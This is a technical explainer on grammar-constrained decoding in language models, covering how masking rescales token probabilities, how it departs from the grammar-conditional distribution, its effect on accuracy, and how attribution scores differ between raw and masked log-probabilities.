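# Explaining grammar-constrained output: raw model logits or the constrained distribution

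## What happens between a model's logits and a schema-valid output?

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model write in an exact format, such as JSON (a text format in which programs exchange data), a database query or program code. While the model writes, separate software blocks every continuation that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to one. Feature attribution methods explain what a model wrote by dividing one number that the model computed among the parts of the input, so that each word of a prompt, for example, receives a score for its contribution. Under a grammar, each piece of output has two probabilities, one from before the blocking and one from after it, so anyone who uses attribution with constrained decoding has to choose which probability to explain.

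Much of the demand for constrained decoding comes from software that uses a model's output directly. A program that parses the output as JSON will fail if the reply opens with a friendly sentence. Developers therefore specify the required fields and permitted values in JSON Schema, a standard notation, and an engine converts the schema into a grammar. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced outputs that follow a developer's schema. The company's earlier JSON mode had made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee that it would match a particular schema.

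How much a model needs constrained decoding depends on the schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on schemas from real projects. Without constraints, it produced compliant output for 90% of a set of simple function-call schemas and 13% of a set of large schemas from GitHub. With Guidance, an open-source constraint engine, the shares rose to 96% and 41%. Most of the remaining failures on the large schemas came from schemas that the engine could not process at all.

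### From logits to a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fixed strings that may be a word, a fragment of a word or a run of punctuation. Its vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can emit, about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1. Given a prompt and whatever output already exists, the model computes one real number for every token v in the vocabulary: the token's logit, ℓ(v). The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

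p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), with the sum over every token w in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes each value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. These probabilities form the raw distribution, p.

A decoding routine picks one token from p, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw, and appends it to the output. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the routine picks an end-of-sequence token.

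### The masking step

Constrained decoding takes place after the model computes its logits and before a token is chosen. An incremental parser reads the output so far piece by piece and tracks its position in a grammar. For JSON, that position includes a stack of the braces and brackets still open. The engine uses the position to work out the allowed set, A, which contains the tokens that may come next. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines this set formally. An ordinary token belongs to A if, once it is added, some further text could still complete the output into a valid string, and the end-of-sequence token belongs to A only if the output is already a valid string.

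The engine then sets the logit of every token outside A to minus infinity. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, softmax gives those tokens no probability. Tokens inside A keep their logits, but the sum underneath now runs over A alone:

q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), with the sum over the tokens w in A.

Dividing top and bottom by the full softmax sum puts the same thing in terms of the raw probabilities. Write Z for the valid mass, the total raw probability of the allowed tokens. Then

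q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

This q is the masked distribution, and the decoding routine picks from it instead of from p.

Suppose a prompt asks for the sentiment of the review "The battery died in a week, but the refund was quick", and the schema permits the values positive, negative and neutral. The logits below are invented, and every token not listed has negligible probability.

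| Token | Logit | Raw probability p | In A? | Masked probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mixed` | 3.0 | 0.644 | no | 0 |
| `positive` | 2.0 | 0.237 | yes | 0.665 |
| `negative` | 1.0 | 0.087 | yes | 0.245 |
| `neutral` | 0.0 | 0.032 | yes | 0.090 |

Here Z is 0.356. The token `positive` is 2.7 times as probable as `negative` both before and after the mask; Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, describe this preservation of relative probabilities as a property of the method. The level is another matter. A token with less than a quarter of the raw probability now has two thirds of the masked one, because the model's favourite is gone. (The preserved ratios are also a fact about single steps: over a whole output, masking generally does not sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, as Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove.)

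Computing A is hard because a model's tokens do not line up with the grammar symbols that a parser works with. One token may contain both a space and a quotation mark, and another may contain half of a variable name. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) call this misalignment the chief source of complexity in constrained decoding engines. Checking 128,000 tokens against the parser at every step would also be slow. The XGrammar engine of Dong and colleagues checks most tokens in advance, since their validity depends only on the parser's position within the current grammar rule. For Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, 1,134 tokens had to be checked against the full stack of open rules, and further preprocessing cut that to 120.

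An engine that gets A wrong changes what the model writes. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) compared masks on grade-school mathematics problems with answers in JSON. A naive mask, which ruled out tokens that span several grammar symbols, lowered the Mistral 7B model's accuracy from 41.5% to 30.8%. With a mask that admitted every valid token, accuracy was 41.8%. Engines can also be too permissive. When Geng and colleagues ran engines through the official JSON Schema test suite, the late-2024 version of XGrammar let through at least one invalid document in each of 38 feature categories, and Guidance did so in one. Anyone computing q after the fact therefore needs the mask the engine actually applied, which may differ from the one the schema implies.

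A depends on the grammar and the output so far, and the prompt affects it only through that output. Replacing the battery review with a complaint about a hotel leaves the three permitted values the same, but changes their probabilities and therefore Z. Alpay and Senturk prove that rewriting the grammar doesn't change A at any step either, as long as the new grammar describes the same set of strings.

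One exception is tasks whose grammar depends on the prompt. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) introduces input-dependent grammars for tasks such as entity disambiguation, where the permitted answers are the candidate entities for a name in the text. The paper gives grammars for 14 language tasks, 13 of which need an input-dependent grammar. In these tasks, editing the input can change the grammar and therefore A.

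### Forced tokens and real choices

Most of a short JSON object is punctuation and field names that the schema requires. The table below shows how the output `{"sentiment": "positive"}` is generated under a schema with one field, three allowed values and fixed spacing, using a toy vocabulary that can tokenize the text in only one way.

| Output so far | Allowed set A | Token emitted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
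| nothing | `{"` | `{"` | forced |
| `{"` | `sentiment` | `sentiment` | forced |
| `{"sentiment` | `": "` | `": "` | forced |
| `{"sentiment": "` | `positive`, `negative`, `neutral` | `positive` | choice |
| `{"sentiment": "positive` | `"}` | `"}` | forced |
| `{"sentiment": "positive"}` | end of sequence | end of sequence | forced |

A token is forced when A has only one member. Z then equals that token's raw probability, so q is p divided by itself, which is 1. If the model gave `{"` a raw probability of one in a thousand because it was likely to open with "Sure, here is the JSON", the decoder would still emit `{"` with certainty. The last row shows a common case. An unconstrained model may well keep writing after the closing brace, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the constrained decoder has to force the end-of-sequence token to keep the output valid.

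*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) proposes a measure called "free bits" for how much choice a mask leaves. It is the sum, over all steps, of the base-2 logarithm of the size of A. Each forced token contributes zero, so the trace above has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, all from the fourth step. The measure counts the allowed tokens but ignores their probabilities, so a step with three allowed tokens scores the same whether the model gives them roughly equal probabilities or puts nearly all the probability on one.

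Unlike this toy vocabulary, most real ones would contain both `{` and `{"`. Both are legal openings, so the grammar forces the text but not the choice of token. The same string can often be tokenized in several ways; `[[[` may be one token, two or three. According to a comment in the source code of vLLM, an open-source system for running language models, an engine can always compute the forced bytes that come next, but can compute forced tokens only for "canonical" tokenizers. A real choice can also take several steps. If the vocabulary has no single tokens for `negative` and `neutral`, the model may first write `ne`, which rules out `positive`, and choose between the other two one step later.

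Some engines save time by inserting text the schema dictates instead of generating it token by token, so the number of tokens they insert roughly indicates how common forced tokens are. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Guidance inserted 15.7 of a median 41.6 tokens this way on function-call schemas, and 4.4 of 28.8 on configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that manages servers. On the large GitHub schemas, it inserted 101 of 211. If an explanation of such an output covers every token, a good part of it may concern text that the schema dictated.

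### Attribution and the number it explains

An attribution method divides a number, F(x), among the parts of the input x. This number is the explanandum, or the thing to be explained. For a language model, x is a list of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Three ways of dividing F are common.

The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which F changes when an input number changes slightly, and often multiplies it by the input. This needs one backward pass through the model, but it can miss an input whose effect has leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

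Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. It requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an embedding of all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

On the flat-topped function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′).

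In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps replaces the integral, so the attributions may not add up to the change in the score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this gap on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With 200 steps, the median gap was still 47% of the change in the score. Holding the routing fixed along the path reduced it to 17%, which suggests that abrupt switches between sub-networks are the main cause.

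The third approach deletes a word or sentence from the input, or replaces it with neutral filler, then runs the model again and records how far F falls. It needs no gradients and matches the everyday sense of a cause as something whose absence would have made a difference. But the scores need not sum to any particular total. If a review contains two sentences that are each enough to settle the verdict, removing either one alone may change nothing, in which case both score zero. The output must also stay fixed during the comparison, since Nguyen notes that re-scoring the original output and generating a new one measure different things.

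All three methods need F to be a single number, and a language model hands over a sequence of tokens with thousands of logits behind each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the question of what counts as "the prediction" among the open difficulties of attribution for language models. Narrowing it to one token helps, but even then a mask leaves more than one candidate. For `positive` in the battery example, with natural logarithms, they are:

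- its raw logit, ℓ = 2.0;
- its raw log-probability, log p = −1.44, which is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum over the whole vocabulary;
- its masked log-probability, log q = −0.41, which is the logit minus the logarithm of the sum over A.

Only the second number's calculation includes the forbidden token `mixed`. An attribution can therefore credit different words of the same review depending on which of the three numbers it explains, so whoever runs it has to pick one.

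## Which distribution does masked decoding sample from?

The battery review involved one real choice, so a single masked probability described the whole output. Most outputs involve many choices, and then "the constrained distribution" can mean two things. It can mean the distribution that results from masking at every step, where each output's probability is the product of its tokens' masked probabilities. It can also mean the model's distribution over complete outputs, with the invalid ones removed and the rest rescaled once. Constrained decoding samples from the first, but Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that users usually intend the second.

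In symbols, let y be a complete output and p(y) its raw probability, which is the product of the raw probabilities of its n tokens. Masking divides each token's probability by the valid mass at that step, so the decoder produces a valid y with probability

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The other candidate is the grammar-conditional distribution, p*:

p*(y) = p(y) / p(valid) if y is valid, and p*(y) = 0 otherwise.

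Here p(valid) is the total raw probability of all valid outputs. It is the same for every y, so if one valid output is three times as probable as another under the model, it is also three times as probable under p*. The product of valid masses differs between outputs because it depends on the tokens the decoder chose. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that masking therefore changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs, and can favor one of two that had equal raw probability.

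### Seventeen valid strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. The vocabulary contains only 0 and 1, every output is five tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 1/2 whatever came before. The grammar `00000 | 1(0|1)^4` permits either five zeros or a 1 followed by any four tokens, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

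| Output | Raw probability | Valid mass at steps 1 to 5 | Probability under masking | Probability under p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `00000` | 1/32 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| each of the 16 strings that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

The grammar allows both tokens at the first step, so the mask changes nothing there and the decoder picks 0 half the time. After a 0, it can only add zeros. The 15 other strings that begin with 0 are invalid, and masking moves all their probability to `00000`, whereas p* spreads it over the 17 valid strings.

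The example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* by Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), who first stated the problem formally and tried the grammar on a real model. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. Under the mask, only 30% did, although eight of the 17 valid strings end in 1. Whenever the first digit was 0, the grammar allowed only `00000`.

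### The missing factor

A decoder could in principle sample from p* one token at a time, but it would need one more quantity. The future validity of a token, written φ(v) here, is the probability that the unconstrained model, having written v, goes on to complete a valid output. Let p(s) be the raw probability of the output so far. The valid outputs that continue with v then have a total raw probability of p(s) × p(v) × φ(v). Under p*, the probability of v is this total divided by the sum of the same totals for all allowed tokens. Since p(s) appears in every one of them, it cancels:

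p*(v) = p(v) φ(v) / Σ p(w) φ(w), with the sum over the tokens w in A.

Setting every φ to 1 turns this into the formula for q. Masking therefore depends on whether a valid completion exists, but not on how likely the model is to write one. In the 17-string example, φ(0) is 1/16, because the model would have to pick 0 four more times, and φ(1) is 1. The weights are 1/32 and 1/2, so under p* the first token is 0 with probability 1/17. After the first token, masking and p* give the same probabilities.

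Nie and colleagues prove that q matches p* at a step exactly when future validity, φ, is equal across the allowed tokens. Even if φ is only 0.001 for every allowed token, it cancels and masking is exact at that step. A forced token also creates no gap at its own step, however improbable it is, because it is the only token allowed. The gap arises earlier, at a step where several tokens are allowed and the model is more likely to write a valid continuation after some than after others.

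The same distortion can occur with JSON schemas. Suppose a schema permits two sentiment values, `positive` and `mixed_signals`, and the model's raw probabilities for the first token are 0.6 for `mixed` and 0.3 for `positive`. After `mixed`, the model would close the quotation marks 95% of the time, which the schema forbids, and continue with `_signals` 5% of the time. After `positive`, it would finish correctly 95% of the time. Masking gives `mixed` a probability of 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%, and then forces the rest of the label. Under p*, the weights are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for `mixed` and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for `positive`, so `mixed` has a probability of less than 10%.

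p* does not obviously give the better answer here. The model's most probable verdict was "mixed", and the closest label in the schema is `mixed_signals`. p* assigns that label very little probability because its spelling is unusual. Masking is biased relative to p*, but p* is only one interpretation of what a user wants.

Computing future validity is the hard part because it requires the total probability of every valid completion, and the number of possible completions grows exponentially with their length. Parsing algorithms usually avoid this growth by reusing results, since two beginnings that leave the parser in the same state have the same valid endings. Park and colleagues explain that this shortcut fails for language models because a neural network's next-token probabilities depend on all the earlier text, so the same endings can have different probabilities after each beginning.

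Nie and colleagues also prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, a class that includes grammars for arbitrarily nested brackets. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses a model that ignores context and gives every token the same probability. For this model, future validity is the share of continuations that are valid, so computing it would also give the number of strings of a given length that the grammar allows.

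Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by running the model without a mask, throwing away invalid outputs and keeping the first valid one, which is an exact sample from p*. But if the model writes a valid output only once in a million attempts, this takes a million attempts on average. It also doesn't give p*(y), the probability that an attribution to p* would need to explain.

### How large is the gap?

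The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the 17 strings, the distance between the distribution produced by masking and p* is 0.44.

Nie and colleagues measured this distance for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on JSON languages with between 3 and 24 valid strings. The distances ranged from 0.174 to 0.681, so the gap can be large even for very simple schemas. For languages this small, a program can list every valid string and compute future validity exactly. Applying the exact correction reduced the distances to zero, up to rounding error, and did the same for JSON languages of up to 2,000 strings.

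They also checked directly which distribution decoders sample from, using speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them together. The standard check preserves whatever target distribution it is given, so if that target is masked, the faster decoder samples from the masked product too. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, covering four model families, the sampled outputs were within 0.007 of the masked product in total variation.

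The most striking number in the paper, 0.996, comes from strings of balanced brackets up to 16 tokens long and three levels deep, but it is a weak argument for p*. In a follow-up run on the same 988 valid strings, the distance was 0.99995, and p* put all but about two ten-billionths of its probability on ending immediately, which produces an empty string. Qwen3-8B was so unlikely to complete any other valid string that sampling exactly from p* would almost always have returned an empty string to a prompt that asked for brackets.

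A large gap can also occur without nesting. In another test, the valid outputs were strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, and a simple artificial model wrote each digit as a 1 with probability 0.7. Masked decoding keeps choosing 1 with that probability until it has written 15 ones, then fills any remaining positions with zeros. Under p*, the first digit is a 1 with probability 0.482, since an early 1 makes it harder to stay within the limit. The total variation distance between the masked distribution and p* was 0.909.

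### Getting closer to p*

Methods that aim for p* differ in how they estimate future validity. Resampling methods learn from the decoder's own attempts. ASAp, proposed by Park and colleagues, starts as ordinary masking, with estimates that are too high. After each output, it lowers the estimates along that path to account for the raw probability of the tokens that the mask blocked, so they approach the true values as samples accumulate. Other methods learn a correction before decoding. SHIM, from Özgü and colleagues, draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, records which ones parse, and trains a small predictor to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's state and the candidate token. During decoding, it adds the logarithm of that estimate to the logit of each allowed token. A third approach uses a simpler stand-in for the language model. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained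 Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, because a hidden Markov model allows exact sums over possible continuations. This model and an automaton that checks the constraint together guide a sequential Monte Carlo sampler, which grows several partial outputs in parallel and keeps or drops them according to weights that steer the group toward p*.

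ASAp converges in theory, but often slowly. Park and colleagues ran it for 2,000 samples per problem with Mistral-7B, and on some problems it had made little progress toward convergence by the end. On one program-writing problem where it converged quickly, 1,588 of its samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On a problem where it converged slowly, ASAp produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363, because masking happened to favor the most probable output. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems.

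SHIM takes much less computation. Özgü and colleagues tested it on 14 grammars for short bit-manipulation programs, measuring the gap from p* with KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Divergence was on average four to five times lower than with masking, and every version of SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long to run as masking. A version based on logistic regression beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and on three of four database queries, but had higher divergence on the fourth. The paper also reports roughly ten times lower divergence than ASAp, but ASAp had only 100 samples per grammar, far fewer than in its original tests.

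The test probably makes masking look better than it is. It compares distributions only over valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, and rescales both to that set. This leaves out any probability a decoder puts on valid strings the model would almost never write. In the Mixtral example, masking went wrong on such a string, `00000`.

A correction trained on one schema may not help much with another. Nie and colleagues trained a predictor of future validity on some JSON schemas, and on eight new ones it reduced Qwen3-8B's average total variation distance from 0.547 to 0.525. On a different set of six schemas, looking one token ahead was worse than no correction, raising the average distance from 0.462 to 0.548. SHIM avoids the transfer problem by training separately for each grammar, which suits a service that uses one schema thousands of times.

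Tests by Dang and colleagues link the gap to accuracy. On function calls in JSON, Llama-3.1-8B got 66.4% right with an ordinary mask. Keeping 16 partial outputs and reweighting them raised this to 69.7%, and adding the largest hidden Markov model raised it to 71.6%. Some of the improvement comes from handling the length limit rather than from a better distribution. An ordinary mask ignores the limit, so about 5% of the outputs in the 16-candidate masked run were still invalid when they reached it. The new method rules out tokens that leave too little room to finish. With the hidden Markov model, generation was 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained decoding.

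### Does masking cost accuracy?

Masks help most when a model can produce the right answer but gets the format wrong. Reddy and colleagues counted an output as a success only if it was both correct and valid. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 13.3% when the prompt described the format and 49.4% with a mask. With worked examples in the prompt and no mask, it scored 48.2%. On translating English into formal logic, none of six models scored above 1% with prompting, but they scored between 15% and 23% with masking. Schema masks reportedly raised pass rates on JSON-Mode-Eval too, but *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) groups that benchmark with others that test for schema-valid JSON, often through syntax or keyword checks, which gives masks an obvious advantage.

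ExtractBench scores the content of each field that a model extracts from a PDF. OpenAI's structured-output mode reportedly cut GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements from 86.9% to 70.0%. The cause is uncertain, because comparing final outputs from a closed service cannot isolate the effect of the mask. The sample is also small, with ten agreements and 269 values to extract. An invalid output gets no credit for any of its fields, so two failed documents could account for a drop of about that size.

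Reddy and colleagues provide more direct evidence that masks can reduce accuracy. They tested six open models on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, in three conditions: an ordinary prompt, a prompt that described the JSON format, and the second prompt with a mask. Describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, fell from 76.0% to 70.8% with the format description, and to 47.6% with the mask.

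The paper attributes the problem to low valid mass, meaning that the model gives little probability to the tokens the grammar allows. When the mask forces an opening brace on a model that was about to write "The answer is 14", the model has to continue from text it was unlikely to write. The paper measures this effect by summing log(1/Z) over the steps, where Z is the valid mass at each step, and averaging the sum over the decoder's outputs. This average equals the KL divergence of the masked decoder's distribution from the model's raw distribution.

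The proposed remedy is draft-conditioned decoding. The model first answers freely, then writes the JSON under a mask in a second pass, with the draft in its context. When the draft already contains the answer, the required punctuation becomes far more probable and Z rises. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy across six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

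Drafting clearly works, but the experiments don't establish that low valid mass was the problem. The schema in the paper's main example has a single field for the final answer, so a masked model has to answer before doing any working. A draft raises the valid mass, but it also lets the model reason before answering. The example suggests that the second effect explains the improvement. When asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, the masked model answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 and the first intermediate result in reaching the correct answer, 14.

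Sampling from p* probably wouldn't fix this either. Every valid output under that schema begins with the same brace and field name, so their low probability cancels out of p* just as it does out of q. Some of the loss that Reddy and colleagues measure is unavoidable, because a sampler that produces only valid outputs must diverge from the raw distribution by at least log(1/p(valid)). The divergence of p* is exactly this minimum, which is 0.91 bits for the 17 strings, compared with 2 bits for masking.

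A schema with a free-text field for working before the answer would help separate the two explanations. The opening brace would be just as improbable as before, but the model could write out its working before giving a number.

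## Why do the raw and constrained scores credit different inputs?

At a single decoding step, the raw and masked log-probabilities of an allowed token differ by one term. Masking divides the raw probability p(y) by the valid mass Z, so taking logarithms gives

log p(y) = log q(y) + log Z.

The single-step results below follow from this identity and the definitions of p, q and Z, not from experiments. They hold for any model and any grammar whose allowed set stays the same when the prompt changes.

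The extra term, log Z, measures how likely the model is to follow the format without the constraint, but only at this step. As in the `mixed_signals` example, Z can be high even when the model is unlikely to finish the chosen label correctly.

### The gap is the attribution of log Z

Many attribution methods are linear in their target, meaning the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions. Gradients are linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and multiplying by the input or averaging along a path preserves this. Deletion is linear too, since the drop in F + G when an input is deleted is the drop in F plus the drop in G. Nguyen describes both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, as linear.

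For any linear method and any input, the identity therefore splits the score:

attribution of log p(y) = attribution of log q(y) + attribution of log Z.

If you explain the same token with the same method before and after the mask, the two scores for an input word differ by exactly that word's score for log Z. A word that doesn't affect the total probability the model gives to tokens the format allows gets the same score both times.

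The split depends on taking the logarithm. On the probability scale, p(y) is q(y) multiplied by Z, so its gradient is Z times the gradient of q(y), plus q(y) times the gradient of Z, and each term depends on both q(y) and Z.

### The mask changes the rivals

The scores' gradients with respect to the logits show where the disagreement comes from. They give the rate at which each score changes when one logit rises and the others stay fixed.

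| Logit that rises | log p(y) | log q(y) | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| y itself | 1 − p(y) | 1 − q(y) | q(y) − p(y) |
| another allowed token v | −p(v) | −q(v) | q(v) − p(v) |
| a forbidden token v | −p(v) | 0 | −p(v) |

The gradient of log p(y) with respect to token v's logit is 1[v = y] − p(v), where 1[v = y] is 1 if v is y and 0 otherwise. The gradient of log q(y) has the same form for allowed tokens, with q in place of p, and is zero for forbidden ones. Masking illegal moves in reinforcement learning likewise makes the gradient zero for their logits.

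To get from logits to an input, multiply each entry by the rate at which the input moves that logit, and add up the results. Collecting terms gives

gradient of log p(y) = (1 − p(y)) × (effect on y's logit − average effect on its rivals' logits).

In the formula for log p(y), the average covers every other token in the vocabulary, weighted by raw probability. The formula for log q(y) replaces p(y) with q(y) and averages over only the other tokens the mask allows. Both scores therefore compare the chosen token with its alternatives, but they use different sets of alternatives.

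In the battery review, the chosen token was `positive`. Before the mask, `mixed` has 84% of the weight among the alternatives to `positive`, `negative` has 11% and `neutral` has 4%. The mask removes `mixed`, which leaves `negative` with 73% and `neutral` with 27%. The word "but" in the review presumably makes `mixed` more likely, so it would count heavily against `positive` in an explanation of log p. In an explanation of log q, "but" matters only if it changes the logit of `positive` relative to that of `negative` or `neutral`.

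Researchers studying image classifiers have made the same comparison. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed explaining a predicted class by subtracting a weighted combination of the other classes' attributions from its own. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, report that for most gradient-based methods this amounts to explaining the class's softmax probability instead of its logit. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a version of this result for Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps over images. The heat map for a probability is a weighted sum of maps that each subtract one other class from the target class.

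Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction helps. They used a bird species classifier and images for which its second choice had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they kept only the regions that counted in the class's favor and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's probability relative to the top two alone, which is a masked probability with two allowed classes. For the second choice, this rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with regions from ordinary Grad-CAM on the logit, and to 0.759 with regions from the contrastive version. Normalized scores evidently do better at finding what separates close rivals. But these images were chosen because they had a strong rival, and that rival appeared in both the explanation and the measurement. A grammar can remove the strongest rival, as it does with `mixed`, so we can't tell from this test whether to explain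 p or q.

### A review word and a format instruction

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Let r stand for a favorable word in a review and f for an instruction to answer in a given format. Each is a single number, 1 when present and 0 when absent, and both are present. The model considers three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Value | In A? | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `positive` | r + 2f | 3 | yes | 0.422 | 0.731 |
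| `negative` | 2f | 2 | yes | 0.155 | 0.269 |
| `Sure` | 3 | 3 | no | 0.422 | 0 |

The instruction raises both labels equally, the review word raises only `positive`, and neither affects `Sure`. The valid mass is 0.578. The gradients for the output `positive` are:

| Number explained | Review word r | Format instruction f |
|---|---|---|
| raw logit | 1 | 2 |
| log p | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| log q | 0.27 | 0 |
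| log Z | 0.31 | 0.84 |

The format instruction gets more credit than the review under log p and none under log q. It helped the model write a label instead of "Sure", but didn't influence which label the model wrote.

The formula from the previous section gives both results for f. Under log p, the instruction raises the logit of `positive` by 2 and the logits of the other tokens by an average of 0.54, since it raises `negative` but not `Sure`. Multiplying the difference of 1.46 by 1 − p(y) = 0.578 gives 0.84. Under log q, the only other token is `negative`, whose logit also rises by 2, so the difference is zero.

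The review word also loses about half its score, because some of its credit under log p came from raising `positive` above `Sure`, a token the mask would have ruled out anyway. So although log Z measures how well the model follows the format, words that aren't about the format can also get credit for it, since a strong cue for one permitted answer makes the model more likely to give a permitted answer.

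The split also appears with methods other than plain gradients. The next table adds Integrated Gradients, with both inputs at zero as the baseline, and deletion, which sets one input to zero at a time. Each cell gives the scores for r and f, in that order.

| Method | log p | log q | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.58, 0.84 | 0.27, 0 | 0.31, 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81, 1.42 | 0.38, 0 | 0.43, 1.42 |
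| Deletion | 0.69, 1.31 | 0.38, 0 | 0.31, 1.31 |

The methods give different amounts, but in every row the log q and log Z scores add up to the log p score, and the instruction has a score of zero under log q.

### The same word can count for and against

An input's contribution can even have opposite signs under the two scores. Suppose the instruction reads "Classify this complaint and return one label", and the word "complaint" tilts the model toward `negative`. Let the logit of `negative` be 3f − 1 instead of 2f. At f = 1 the logit is still 2, so all the probabilities stay the same, but the instruction now raises the logit of `negative` faster than that of `positive`.

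The gradient for f is now +0.69 under log p and −0.27 under log q. The instruction supports `positive` before the mask because it moves probability from `Sure` to the labels, and that gain outweighs the shift toward `negative`. The mask removes `Sure`, so only the shift toward `negative` remains. Deletion gives scores with the same signs, +1.28 under log p and −0.19 under log q.

Someone trying to fix a classifier could make opposite decisions depending on which score they explain. With log p, they have reason to keep the instruction because it supports the answer, but with log q they have reason to change it, because its wording makes `positive` less likely when the mask is on.

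### Where the split fails

Many published heat maps discard the sign of each score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods for images consistently depended on taking absolute values. Without the signs, the parts no longer add up. In the tilted example, f's scores of −0.27 for log q and +0.96 for log Z add up to 0.69, but their absolute values add up to 1.23.

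In a language model, each token's embedding contains many numbers, and so does its gradient. Tools need one score per token, and often use the length, or norm, of the gradient vector. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for attributing generated text, uses this score in its translation experiments. The part due to log Z can be isolated by subtracting the gradient vectors for log q from those for log p and then computing the lengths. Subtracting one finished heat map from the other gives a different answer, because the difference between two vectors' lengths is generally not the length of their difference.

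Attention weights fail for another reason. They record how strongly the model's layers draw on each earlier token, and some researchers read them as importance scores. Sarti and colleagues class them as a method based on the model's internals, whereas gradient and perturbation methods rely on its outputs. The network computes attention weights before the mask is applied, so at a given step they are the same for p and q and can't show that the two scores differ.

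### Explaining the logit does not avoid the choice

The mask doesn't change the logits of allowed tokens, so an attribution of an allowed token's raw logit is the same with or without the mask. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider an input that raises every logit equally. The gradient of the softmax output with respect to that input is zero, but the gradient of the logit can be arbitrarily large. If the instruction in the worked example also raised `Sure` by 2, its score would be 0 under both log p and log q, but still 2 under the logit.

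*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the more general point that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily while leaving the training loss unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on an image classifier, which was modified to add the same quantity to every class score, based on one corner of a late layer. This strongly distorted the heat maps based on logits, but the predictions and the heat maps based on probabilities did not change.

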